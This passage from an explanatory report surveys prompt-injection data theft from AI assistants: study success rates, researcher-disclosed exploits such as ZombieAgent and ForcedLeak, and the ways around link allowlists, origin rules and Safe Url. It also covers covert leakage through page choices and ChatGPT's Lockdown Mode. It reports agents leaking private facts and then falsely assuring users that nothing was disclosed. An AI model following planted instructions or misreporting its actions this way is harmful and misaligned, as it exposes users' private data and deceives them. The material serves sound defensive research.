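A chat product adds its own instructions and safeguards to the model, so attacks may succeed at a different rate than they do against the model alone. Rahman and Kim asked ChatGPT to summarise four kinds of poisoned page, three of which came from their earlier tests. It did not reveal the secret in any of the 48 valid trials, a result compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.4 percent. GPT-4o had leaked the secret up to 100 percent of the time with such pages when the researchers used it through OpenAI's developer interface. They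 could not tell whether ChatGPT was running a different model, filtering the pages or following stricter instructions. They also checked only whether the secret appeared in the reply, and connected no apps that could have sent it elsewhere.

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, got a very different result from a chatbot that used ChatGPT 5.3. In this *black-box* test, the attackers knew nothing about the system's internal workings and controlled only a web page. A new technique, which gets the model to misread the user's request as an example, succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts, or 72 percent. An old one, which pretends that the user's task is already complete, succeeded in 4 of 136, or 3 percent, so testing it alone would have made the chatbot seem fairly safe.

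These figures measure how often the chatbot followed a planted instruction, which alone does not mean that data was stolen. Yang and colleagues demonstrated an actual leak only as a proof of concept on ChatGPT 5.2, in which an invented birthday reached their server's log as part of a web address. They give no success rate for the full attack, which also required a jailbreak. They tested only in Korean, and their method requires the attacker to predict what the user will ask. The 72 percent rate therefore applies to one situation that favours the attacker, but it shows that a recent ChatGPT model could fail often against an unfamiliar technique.

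### Results for newer models

In October 2025, models from different companies already varied widely in how often they leaked data. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, gave an agent a web search tool and a company knowledge base that contained a secret. They tried many variants of one planted instruction, once each. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4 percent of attempts and GPT-5 nano in none. Size explained little of the difference, and how a company trains its models seems to matter more. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters leaked the secret in 28.3 percent of attempts, and a Gemini 1.5 model with 8 billion did so in 0.3 percent.

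Developers now publish such tests in *system cards*, documents that describe how a model performed before release. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the June card for Claude Fable 5, which includes *adaptive* attacks, where the attacker changes the text in response to the model's behaviour. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the July card for Claude Opus 5 and a general test by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes attacks on GPT-5.6 by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models.

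| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% (Opus 4.8: 2.09%) | Digital Applied |
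| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by GPT-Red | Average over attempts | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | Average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The same model's results can vary widely between settings. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the restricted coding test, but one attempt in six did when the model operated a graphical interface. Indirect attacks, the usual kind in data theft, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones. The other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had similar indirect rates of 3.32 and 2.94 percent. TechRepublic points out that the GPT-5.6 rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

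OpenAI reported further progress in September 2026, calling GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, when the company updated the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This also applies to injection tests. If an attack had a 2 percent chance of success in each browsing scenario, for example, it would still fail in all of 129 independent scenarios about 7 percent of the time.

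One independent test illustrates how results depend on the setting. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) asked Anthropic's programming agent to summarise a set of files containing little more than a short description. The planted text tried to get the agent to run an unknown program. In ten experiments with Fable 5, the agent twice inspected the program and refused to run it, and safety classifiers reacted four times. In some of the others, the agent ran the program without asking the user. The researcher thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which ran the program more reliably. Ten experiments are too few to give a useful rate, and running an unknown program is not in itself data theft. The test does show that a determined individual could defeat a model that had scored 0.41 percent in an adaptive coding test.

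### From one attempt to many

An attacker who can keep trying is likely to succeed eventually, even with a 1 percent chance per attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At the 3.77 percent success rate that OpenAI measured for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, it is about 98 percent.

Real attempts can be far from independent, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. Each attempt had a 17.8 percent chance of success, so the same calculation predicts a 79 percent chance of success after eight attempts. In the test, reaching that level took 200 attempts. Attacks probably succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and almost never in others, so further attempts in the harder scenarios achieved little.

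The calculation can also give too low a figure. The wordings that Rahman and Kim tested on GPT-4o had an average success rate of 52 percent. For these, the calculation gives a success rate of 89 percent after three attempts, but the researchers calculated 96 percent. Their attacker never repeats a wording that has already failed.

Attackers can target many people at once. Someone who sends the same email to 10,000 users can expect about 100 thefts at a 1 percent success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. However, each user must first ask the assistant to read the email, and a provider that notices thousands of similar messages can block them. Laboratory tests usually leave out both obstacles.

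### Attacks outside the laboratory

Planted instructions are already on the public web, but few are meant to extract private data. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for almost 4,000 known phrases, and added results from two search services that scan the internet for servers. They checked the matches and found 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. Only 13 of these instructions, on ten hosts, were meant to extract information. Nine targeted the model's system prompt and four targeted other secrets.

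Most of the rest had nothing to do with theft. The largest group, 8,469 cases, told the AI system to produce nonsense. Thousands of others came from site owners who wanted to stop AI systems from reusing their content or to identify automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by demanding a favourable review. Around 70 percent of all instructions were in parts of a page that browsers do not display.

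Khodayari and colleagues also took 100 of these texts, presented each in four formats to 13 models, and asked them to summarize the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small models followed it in 8 percent of trials when they received the page as plain text, without the formatting that shows what a human reader would see. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6 percent of trials across all formats. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

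These low numbers are for ordinary planted text, most of it crude. A search for known phrases would miss an attack written like a business email, the kind OpenAI considers most effective. It also cannot reach private mailboxes or pages that show the instruction only to AI systems. Thirteen is therefore a minimum. The activity may also be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

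A planted instruction is evidence that someone attempted an attack, or at least prepared one. None of these studies confirms that a criminal has stolen a chat user's private data this way. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the other product cases were demonstrations by researchers. OpenAI writes about "real-world" attacks on ChatGPT, but the email it prints also came from researchers, and OpenAI does not say how many of the attacks it knows of were criminal. Thefts by a method like ShadowLeak could have gone unnoticed. The public evidence shows that the attacks work, but not how often anyone uses them to steal data.

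### Would better models make restrictions unnecessary?

The argument for relying on better models is that they have improved quickly. In February 2026, attackers with 200 attempts could defeat Opus 4.6 more than half the time in one setting, even with safeguards on. In July, Opus 5 withstood attacks in all 129 browsing scenarios. Those two tests differed, but Gray Swan's test was the same for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who was more excited by Opus 5's resistance to injection than by any of its other scores.

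Employers also accept some risk from people. A secretary who reads the mail may fall for a con artist, but few companies cut off the secretary's telephone to prevent this. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person. If an assistant reached that level, users in lockdown mode would give up useful features every day to prevent a theft less likely than others they already tolerate.

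A text that fools one copy of a model may fool every copy, so a single discovery can threaten millions of users until the provider reacts, whereas a con artist has to deceive people one at a time. OpenAI adds that using a highly intelligent model is not always feasible or cost-effective. Many products will run cheaper models, and small models did worst in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues. As The Decoder notes, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

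There is only weak evidence for Lan and colleagues' suggestion that better models may be more at risk because they follow instructions more reliably and handle complicated ones better. Copilot Cowork leaked more documents when it used a more capable model, but Rall and colleagues found no clear connection between a model's size and its vulnerability, and Anthropic's newer models have become harder to fool.

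Better models have made these attacks less likely to succeed, which may be enough protection for someone with little private data in the assistant's reach. It is less reassuring for people whose data would do lasting harm if it leaked even once. The low success rates all come from tests of known attacks, and the rate against GPT-4o rose from zero to 100 percent when two researchers changed the wording. A restriction that completely blocks the route an attack uses would have stopped both wordings.

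## Can an assistant browse safely if every link is checked first?

Blocking an assistant from contacting other websites prevents it from leaking data to them, but also prevents it from looking anything up online. Vendors have therefore tried to let assistants browse while using ordinary, deterministic software to check each address before the assistant opens it.

Current products use three kinds of check. A *domain allowlist* permits only the sites on a list. An *origin rule* depends on where the assistant got the address. A *public-index check* looks up the whole address in a record of pages that a crawler has found on the open web.

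### Domain allowlists

With a domain allowlist, the software sends a request only if the part of the address that names the site, such as example.com, is on the list. A strict list blocked every attack that Rahman and Kim tried, but it also blocks legitimate traffic to any site not on it.

The rule guarantees only that the request goes to a listed domain. The data in it can still leak if any of those domains passes it to an outsider, which depends on how other companies run their sites.

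In Superhuman, the browser could load images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same domain and stores data sent in a URL, and anyone can create a form there and read the entries. Willison recounts that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email got the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and fixed the fault.

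A domain on a permitted list can also change hands. In September 2025, Sasi Levi and the company Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building AI agents. The attacker's text arrived through a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent put potential customers' email addresses into the URL of an image. Salesforce's list of permitted image sources still included a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list and added a second one, called Trusted URLs, which limits the links the agent may produce.

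Even a vendor's own domain can be unsafe. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, sends traffic only to listed domains, which included the one for Anthropic's API. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that planted instructions containing an attacker's API key could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The upload passed the domain check because it went to Anthropic, and the check doesn't cover which account receives the data. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had already described the same weakness in Claude's code execution feature in *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red.

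Some allowlists contain more obvious mistakes. According to Willison, the default list for the browser in Google's Antigravity included webhook.site, a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) also gives redirects as one reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites have links that immediately forward visitors elsewhere. If the software checks only the first domain, a request can pass through a trusted site and end at the attacker's. An earlier check in ChatGPT was vulnerable to this because it accepted links to bing.com, and Bing wraps its search results in bing.com links that forward to the actual sites. The security company Tenable (2025) used such links to get past the check and called them "essentially an open redirect as a service".

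Software can handle ordinary redirects by checking each new destination before following it. That would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the permitted Teams service fetched the attacker's address itself. The user's browser made only one request, to Microsoft, so it had no second destination to check.

A list of allowed domains is safe only if none of them ever forwards requests, stores data for strangers or expires. Anthropic lets developers restrict its fetch tool to such a list. Willison thinks they could build useful products that way, but calls finding suitable domains "a tricky proposition". A list short enough to verify also excludes most of the web. OpenAI objects that strict lists produce frequent false alarms, which can get people used to clicking through warnings.

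Google's Gemini assistant does not display images from outside sites, so Google (2025) considers the EchoLeak method inapplicable to it. Gemini checks links with Google Safe Browsing, a service that separates safe addresses from unsafe ones. Such a service works best against sites with a known history, but an attacker can register a new domain for each attack.

### Rules about where a link came from

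In most of the thefts described so far, the model composed an address that contained the private data. An origin rule forbids this. The software records every address that has appeared in the conversation from an approved origin. When the model tries to open a page, the software refuses unless that exact address is in the record, so the model can only choose among recorded addresses.

Anthropic applied such a rule to the fetch tool it released to developers in September 2025. Claude could open addresses from the user's messages, search results, pages it had already fetched and the results of tools the developer ran. It could not open addresses that it had made up or that came from its code sandbox, where a program could have assembled them. Anthropic warned that some risk remained and recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that was not sensitive.

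Willison noticed a weakness in the list of approved sources for links. Many applications paste outside text, such as an email, into what the model receives as the user's message, so an attacker's link in that email counts as one from the user. He still considered the ban on the model composing its own addresses the most protective part of the rule, because the common attacks depend on the model doing so.

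OpenAI introduced a similar rule after ShadowLeak. ChatGPT would open a link only exactly as it had received it, even when told to add something. Radware, which had found ShadowLeak, describes in *ZombieAgent* how it got past this rule. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made link for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them in an order that spelled out the private data. This didn't break the rule because ChatGPT never altered a link, and the attacker could read the data from the server's log.

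The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and three days later it sent OpenAI an improved version of the attack that succeeded 100 percent of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

Radware also got around a rule that stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's links if they came from a stored memory. The researchers stored only an instruction to read a particular email whenever the user sent a message, and put the links in that email. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from using its memory after it had used a connected app in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then the app. After a single hostile file had planted the instruction, the leak continued in later chats.

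OpenAI responded by tightening the rule for links from emails. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT may no longer open a link just because it appears in a message. The address must meet another condition, such as being in a well-known public index.

Claude's rule failed in much the same way seven months later, in July 2026, when Ayush Paul built a website for an invented coffee shop and got Claude to visit it. Claude's chat product keeps memories of earlier conversations, so it held private data that could be stolen. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the weak point was Claude's permission to open links from pages it had already fetched. Paul's site offered a link for each letter, and each link led to a page with another set. On the pretext of finding the user's profile, Paul got Claude to spell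 out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links letter by letter. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the address would have seen nothing odd.

The blogger dyb adds in *The Read-Only Lie* that Paul had never told Claude his home city, and that Claude inferred it from the name of a school programming event. Deleting obviously sensitive memories may therefore not be enough, because a model can infer private facts from harmless ones.

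Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid Paul no reward. It then removed the permission, so Claude can no longer follow links it finds in fetched pages. This stops an attacker from leading Claude through a chain of pages on the attacker's site. It also makes research harder, because Claude can't follow links from one page of a manual to the next. It has to find each page by searching or get the address from the user.

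dyb proposes a less strict rule that would let Claude follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation. This would require one extra confirmation. He also suggests watching for a series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. But the pages of a long document can produce a similar pattern, so the software would need other signals too, and its judgement could still be wrong.

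### OpenAI's public index

OpenAI's general solution, which it calls Safe Url, concerns the whole address and not just the domain. OpenAI describes the procedure in its January 2026 post:

1. A crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to open a page or load an image automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's record.
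3. If the address is there, ChatGPT opens it.
4. If not, the software either tells ChatGPT to try another site or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address and says that it may contain information from the conversation.

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger says that, as far as he knows, ChatGPT also treats an address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of the chat.

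An address that the crawler found independently of any conversation is very unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If an attacker gets ChatGPT to add Maria's appointment to an address, the resulting address is new, so the crawler will not have seen it. Checking the full address also helps where domain allowlists fail. The address of a Google form with stolen text attached is new even though Google's domain is well known. Redirects also do less harm, because an indexed link contains no private text to pass to the next server.

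OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak the user's data through the address itself when it fetches something. An indexed page can pass the check and still contain false claims or planted instructions, which ChatGPT will read.

The check also stops many harmless requests. A page published an hour ago may not be in the index yet, and some addresses are created only when someone searches for a certain train on a certain day. The user must decide whether to allow these requests, so the guarantee depends on whether the user reads the warning.

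In early 2023, Rehberger reported that ChatGPT could leak data through images. OpenAI added its first check, called url_safe, that December, but did not explain how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger found several ways around it, and Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* demonstrates one that could send a user's past chats to an outside server. Some of OpenAI's apps, including those for the Mac and iPhone, didn't have the check. He reports that further changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks he had shown.

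He considers the present design a significant improvement, though not a complete solution, and praises OpenAI for publishing the details in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. His main practical worry is that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may release a feature without it. In a related case, the sandbox that Check Point Research examined sent name lookups outside OpenAI's systems without opening any web address, so a check on addresses would not have applied.

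### How much a choice of pages can reveal

Even if every address is public, the site's owner can see which pages the assistant opens. Rehberger pointed this out in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges it too. An attacker needs only a site with enough indexed pages and planted text that assigns a meaning to each page.

One *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among *k* equally likely pages carries log₂ *k* bits. Suppose the attacker has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. Rehberger thinks any larger blog probably has that many already. One choice carries log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, so eight choices carry about 41 bits, enough for any eight-character password made of lower-case letters and digits.

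Rehberger suggests that OpenAI could either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit never reaches the attacker's server, or forbid the agent to open the same address twice in one session. With either change, each page appears in the attacker's log at most once. A stronger measure would also hide the order of the visits, for example by shuffling the requests. The table gives the upper bounds for eight visits to a site with 36 pages.

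| What the attacker can see | Number of possible messages | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit, in order, with repeats | 36⁸, about 2.8 trillion | 41.4 bits |
| Each page at most once, in order | 36 × 35 × … × 29, about 1.2 trillion | 40.2 bits |
| Each page at most once, order hidden | 36!/(8! × 28!), about 30 million | 24.9 bits |

Forbidding repeats reduces the leak by only about one bit, because most sequences of eight pages contain few repeats or none. Hiding the order reduces it by another 15 bits, since any eight different pages can be arranged in 8! (40,320) orders.

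Neither measure protects a short secret. The date of Maria's dental appointment is one of about 365 in the coming year, or 8.5 bits of information. Two page visits can reveal it even under both restrictions, because 36 pages form 630 different pairs. Revealing a date of birth within the past hundred years, which has about 36,500 possibilities, takes three visits with no restriction and four with both.

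For long secrets, the ban on repeats is more useful than the table suggests. An attacker could otherwise extract data for as long as the assistant keeps opening pages, but the ban limits 36 pages to at most about 140 bits per session. Hiding the order as well lowers the limit to 36 bits, because the attacker then learns only whether the assistant opened each page. dyb estimates that Paul's attack on Claude used about 30 choices among 27 links, or about 143 bits, so the ban alone would barely have limited a message of that length.

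The attacker can also use more pages. Rehberger mentions sites with thousands of addresses, where each page could stand for a whole word. With 1,000 pages, eight visits can carry about 80 bits. If the assistant can't visit a page twice and the attacker can't see the order of the visits, they can still carry about 64 bits.

Limiting the number of visits works on a site of any size, because each visit raises the maximum amount of data that can leak. In 2024, ChatGPT would open no more than ten addresses per prompt. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an early letter-by-letter attack that could therefore send only ten characters per prompt. Anthropic's fetch tool has a similar setting for developers. But ten visits to a site with 36 pages can still leak about 52 bits, and a much lower limit would interfere with ordinary research.

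These figures are upper bounds on how much information the choice of pages can carry. A real attack may leak much less, because the model has to follow the attacker's scheme without mistakes. The small model that Lan and colleagues tested often failed when it had to spread a secret over several requests, but ZombieAgent's success rate suggests that such mistakes offer little protection with a more capable model. The table leaves out the time between visits, which can also carry some information.

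It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has adopted either of Rehberger's suggestions for ordinary browsing. He had not tested for them when he wrote, and OpenAI's post mentions neither. In 2023 he guessed that ChatGPT might look images up in Bing's index, and OpenAI has adopted a similar approach with an index of its own. Lockdown Mode goes further than his suggestions by limiting browsing to cached pages.

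### Leaks through ordinary choices

An assistant's choice of pages may reveal private information even if nobody has told the assistant to spell it out. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested this with four research and programming agents, each running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. While researching a user's question, an agent came across a link to further references, which led to the attacker's site. The site offered a few references on different subjects. The agent picked the one it needed, and the next page offered narrower subjects within it. After about six such choices per question, the attacker used another language model to reconstruct the question.

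The researchers scored the reconstructions from 0 to 1 with a measure called F1, which is high only if the attacker finds most of the right concepts and few wrong ones. The agent followed the trail for 94 percent of 500 questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the average score for those was 0.89. A conventional attack, which used planted instructions to send data out, succeeded in 0.38 percent of attempts on the same systems.

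Liang and colleagues also measured how often the attacker could identify the agent's need from a single choice. The attacker was right 93.8 percent of the time when a page offered four clearly different references, but only 50 percent of the time with 16. If the errors fell evenly on the other options, each choice among four conveyed about 1.6 of a possible two bits, and each choice among 16 about 1.0 of a possible four. More options therefore helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, which explains why the attack narrowed the subject down in small steps.

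Four published defences, including Spotlighting and a system that tracks where private data flows, lowered the F1 score by at most 0.03. These defences check for hostile instructions, actions that don't fit the task, or private text on its way out, and the attack needed none of these. The researchers did not test an origin rule or a public index. Claude's current rule would stop an agent from following the first link. Safe Url would flag pages that the attacker's site had just created, but it would allow the same kind of choice among pages already in its index.

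A browsing agent can leak personal data even to a website that isn't hostile. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave browsing agents two tasks in a row and told them not to reveal the user's personal details to any website. In one example, the agent looked up the user's role in a trade union and then registered the user for a community event. The event's site let people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or without one. In 90.3 percent of sessions, the agent chose the union, and the site's log recorded the user's connection to it.

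Across 20 kinds of private fact and six models, the agents gave the fact away in 61.1 percent of the sessions in which they knew it. The general option always completed the task equally well. The researchers varied which fact was true, so an agent that just favoured one option would have matched the true fact only some of the time. Agents leaked the fact in 56.7 percent of the sessions in which they had written in their notes that they must not share it. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

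The records and websites were invented, and the pages were designed so that one option matched the secret. Real sites will often reveal less. But checking addresses could not have prevented these leaks, because every option was a legitimate part of a site the user had asked the agent to visit.

To prevent these leaks, software has to keep the assistant's requests from revealing which pages it needs. Liang and colleagues built a system that downloads everything a page links to, whatever the user has asked, and lets the agent choose among the local copies. If the agent needs something else, the system requests it together with randomly chosen pages, in random order. The attacker still found nearly all of the right subjects, but among many irrelevant ones, which lowered the attacker's F1 score from 0.89 to 0.39.

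The system fetched more than four times as many pages and used up to 30 percent more of the model's computing time. It also left some information exposed. When the researchers replaced one agent's choices with random ones, the attacker's score was only 0.10.

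## What does ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switch off, and what stays on?

When ChatGPT browses in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, it reads copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored instead of the live pages. Because ChatGPT never contacts the website, the website's operator cannot learn anything from which pages it chooses. Lockdown Mode also switches off most of the other features that send requests to outside systems.

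OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. At first, only organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans could use it. OpenAI intended it for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and planned to release a consumer version in the following months.

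On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began extending the mode to personal accounts and to "self-serve" ChatGPT Business accounts, which customers set up themselves. Willison quoted that week's help page, which listed the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026) for 4 June describe the mode as available to all logged-in users, but according to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, availability depends on the account, the workspace and the progress of the rollout.

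The mode is optional. Personal users turn it on in the security section of their settings. They can turn it off for one chat without affecting the others. They do this from a label beside the message box on the web or from the chat's menu.

### The last step of a theft

According to OpenAI, Lockdown Mode is meant to help stop the last step of a theft by prompt injection, in which the data leaves, by restricting network requests that could carry the data to an attacker. The mode therefore mainly restricts one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, the route out. Planted text can still reach the model in a cached web page or an uploaded file, and it can still change ChatGPT's behaviour or make an answer wrong.

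In February, OpenAI described the restrictions as deterministic and said it turns some features off completely when it cannot give strong deterministic guarantees that data is safe. This is probably why web search stays on in a reduced form while deep research is switched off.

Willison welcomed the mode but, according to Mascellino (2026) in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*, also concluded that ChatGPT without it cannot fully block a determined attempt to extract data. OpenAI expects the mode to reduce the risk substantially but does not guarantee that data cannot leave.

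### The restricted features

Normally, a site's owner can record the visit when ChatGPT opens a web page, even one that Safe Url allows. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads a stored copy of the page instead, and OpenAI says that no live network requests leave its controlled network.

Cached browsing blocks two ways of stealing data. In ShadowLeak, the deep research agent sent private data out in a web address. With cached browsing, ChatGPT only looks for the address among its stored pages, so it does not send the data out. An attacker also cannot learn private data from which pages ChatGPT chooses to open, because opening a stored copy adds no visit to the site's log.

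This protection depends on how OpenAI fills the cache. If a user's failed request for a page caused a crawler to fetch that page an hour later, the site's owner would still receive the address. OpenAI has said the crawler behind Safe Url has no access to users' conversations. If the same kind of crawler fills the cache, a conversation cannot influence what it fetches.

A search query can also contain private text, which another company's search engine would receive. OpenAI offers company workspaces a similar restriction called offline web search, which uses only content that OpenAI has indexed and cached. OpenAI says this reduces the chance that a query goes to a live external search provider. It also says that ChatGPT may have no web search in some restricted workspaces.

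Offline web search uses cached results, which can be out of date, incomplete or missing. ChatGPT may not be able to show when OpenAI stored a page, so OpenAI advises against using these results to prove what a page contained at a given time. If a page is missing, the user can upload the material or paste its text into the chat.

Well-known sites seem to remain readable. Peec, a company that studies how AI search tools find content, asked ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode for the latest home pages of several publications about search engines, and ChatGPT returned them from its cache (*ChatGPT caches pages instead of fetching them live*, 2026). The test covered prominent publishers, so it gives little idea of how often the cache lacks a more obscure page.

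In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT also may not display images in regular answers or retrieve them from the web, according to the help page. This closes the route that EchoLeak used in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Users can still upload their own images, and ChatGPT can still generate new ones if the account allows it.

Lockdown Mode switches off deep research, which ShadowLeak exploited, and the shopping research feature built on it. It also switches off agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates a web browser to carry out a task. An agent that can fill in forms can leak data without putting any of it into a web address. For example, it could type the user's details into an ordinary public form and submit it, and a check on the form's address would not reveal what the agent typed.

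The mode also blocks network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, a workspace beside the chat for editing documents and programs. Without the mode, a user can approve a request from such code to contact an outside system. Lockdown Mode removes that option, so an attacker can no longer trick the user into approving a request.

The restriction on Canvas affects fewer people than it did in February, because OpenAI removed Canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking on 28 May 2026, a week before personal accounts received Lockdown Mode. OpenAI moved Canvas's writing and coding functions into the chat. Paid users could keep using Canvas with older models for a limited time.

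Finally, ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis. The web address it requests for a download can contain private data, just as an image address can. The restriction also removes one way for an attacker's text to enter the conversation, since ChatGPT cannot by itself fetch a spreadsheet containing that text. It can still analyse any file that the user uploads.

### What the mode leaves unchanged

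Lockdown Mode does not affect memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, so ChatGPT can still use facts from earlier chats, and users can still upload confidential files. Administrators of company workspaces can restrict many of these functions separately.

Lockdown Mode also does not change whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models, which personal users control in their data settings. Nor does it change which records of ChatGPT use are available to an organisation's administrators. The mode is meant to protect against outsiders who plant instructions, so it does not govern what OpenAI or an employer may do with data.

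Lockdown Mode does not change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. This became easier to overlook in July 2026, when OpenAI released a desktop app that combines ordinary chat, Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that can use connected apps and files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) date the launch of ChatGPT Work to 9 July. The help page for Lockdown Mode lists agent mode as disabled but does not mention Work.

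OpenAI has also changed or removed some of the rules it published in June. One concerned Developer Mode, which lets people connect ChatGPT to tools they have built or added themselves, including tools that can change data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that users could not have Developer Mode and Lockdown Mode on at the same time. OpenAI's current help page for Lockdown Mode does not include this rule.

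### Two sets of rules for apps

On personal and self-serve Business accounts, OpenAI decides which app functions remain available. Lockdown Mode blocks write actions and live access to outside services where they conflict with its protections. It also disables shopping agents and Finances, a feature that reads a user's bank and investment accounts.

Suppose Maria turned on Lockdown Mode in a personal ChatGPT account and asked for her daily email summary. If ChatGPT needed live access to her mailbox, the mode would block the request before the stranger's message reached the model, so she would get no summary. She could still paste in the messages she wanted to discuss. If one contained planted instructions, ChatGPT could not use the mail app to send her data to the stranger.

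Some apps used to offer a compromise called *sync*, which copied content from a service to OpenAI in advance so that ChatGPT could search the copy without contacting the service. In June, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI's guidance for administrators rated these apps as lower risk because a query caused no live network request.

On 14 August 2026, OpenAI disabled the synced connections that individual users had set up, and by 16 October it had also retired the ones that administrators managed. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* now directs people who used synced Google Drive files to the live app. The Lockdown Mode help page still lists "administrator-managed indexed sources" as an option that some workspaces may have, but most users can now connect only through an app that makes live requests.

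In a *managed workspace*, a shared ChatGPT environment that an organisation runs, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app. OpenAI lets the organisation's administrators choose which ones stay on because some organisations depend on apps for critical work.

To apply the mode, a workspace owner creates a *role* (a named set of permissions), designates it as a Lockdown Mode role and assigns it to the people or groups who need protection. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains how this role interacts with ordinary ones. If any ordinary role allows a feature such as web search, the employee has it, even if another ordinary role denies it. But a restriction in a Lockdown Mode role applies even if every other role allows the feature.

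This prevents a common accident in which an employee regains live browsing by joining a project group with broad permissions. To restore browsing, an owner has to remove the Lockdown Mode role from the employee, or from the group through which the employee received the role.

Administrators can choose individual actions as well as whole apps. For example, where an app supports it, they can let ChatGPT read calendar entries without letting it create or change them. They can also decide whether ChatGPT enables all new actions an app gains, only the read actions, or none. Choosing none affects only future actions, so a write action that an administrator has already enabled stays enabled.

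A separate setting controls when ChatGPT asks for the user's approval before using an app. The strictest option requires approval for every read and write, and the loosest, available only for some apps, requires none. None of the options can enable an action that an administrator has turned off.

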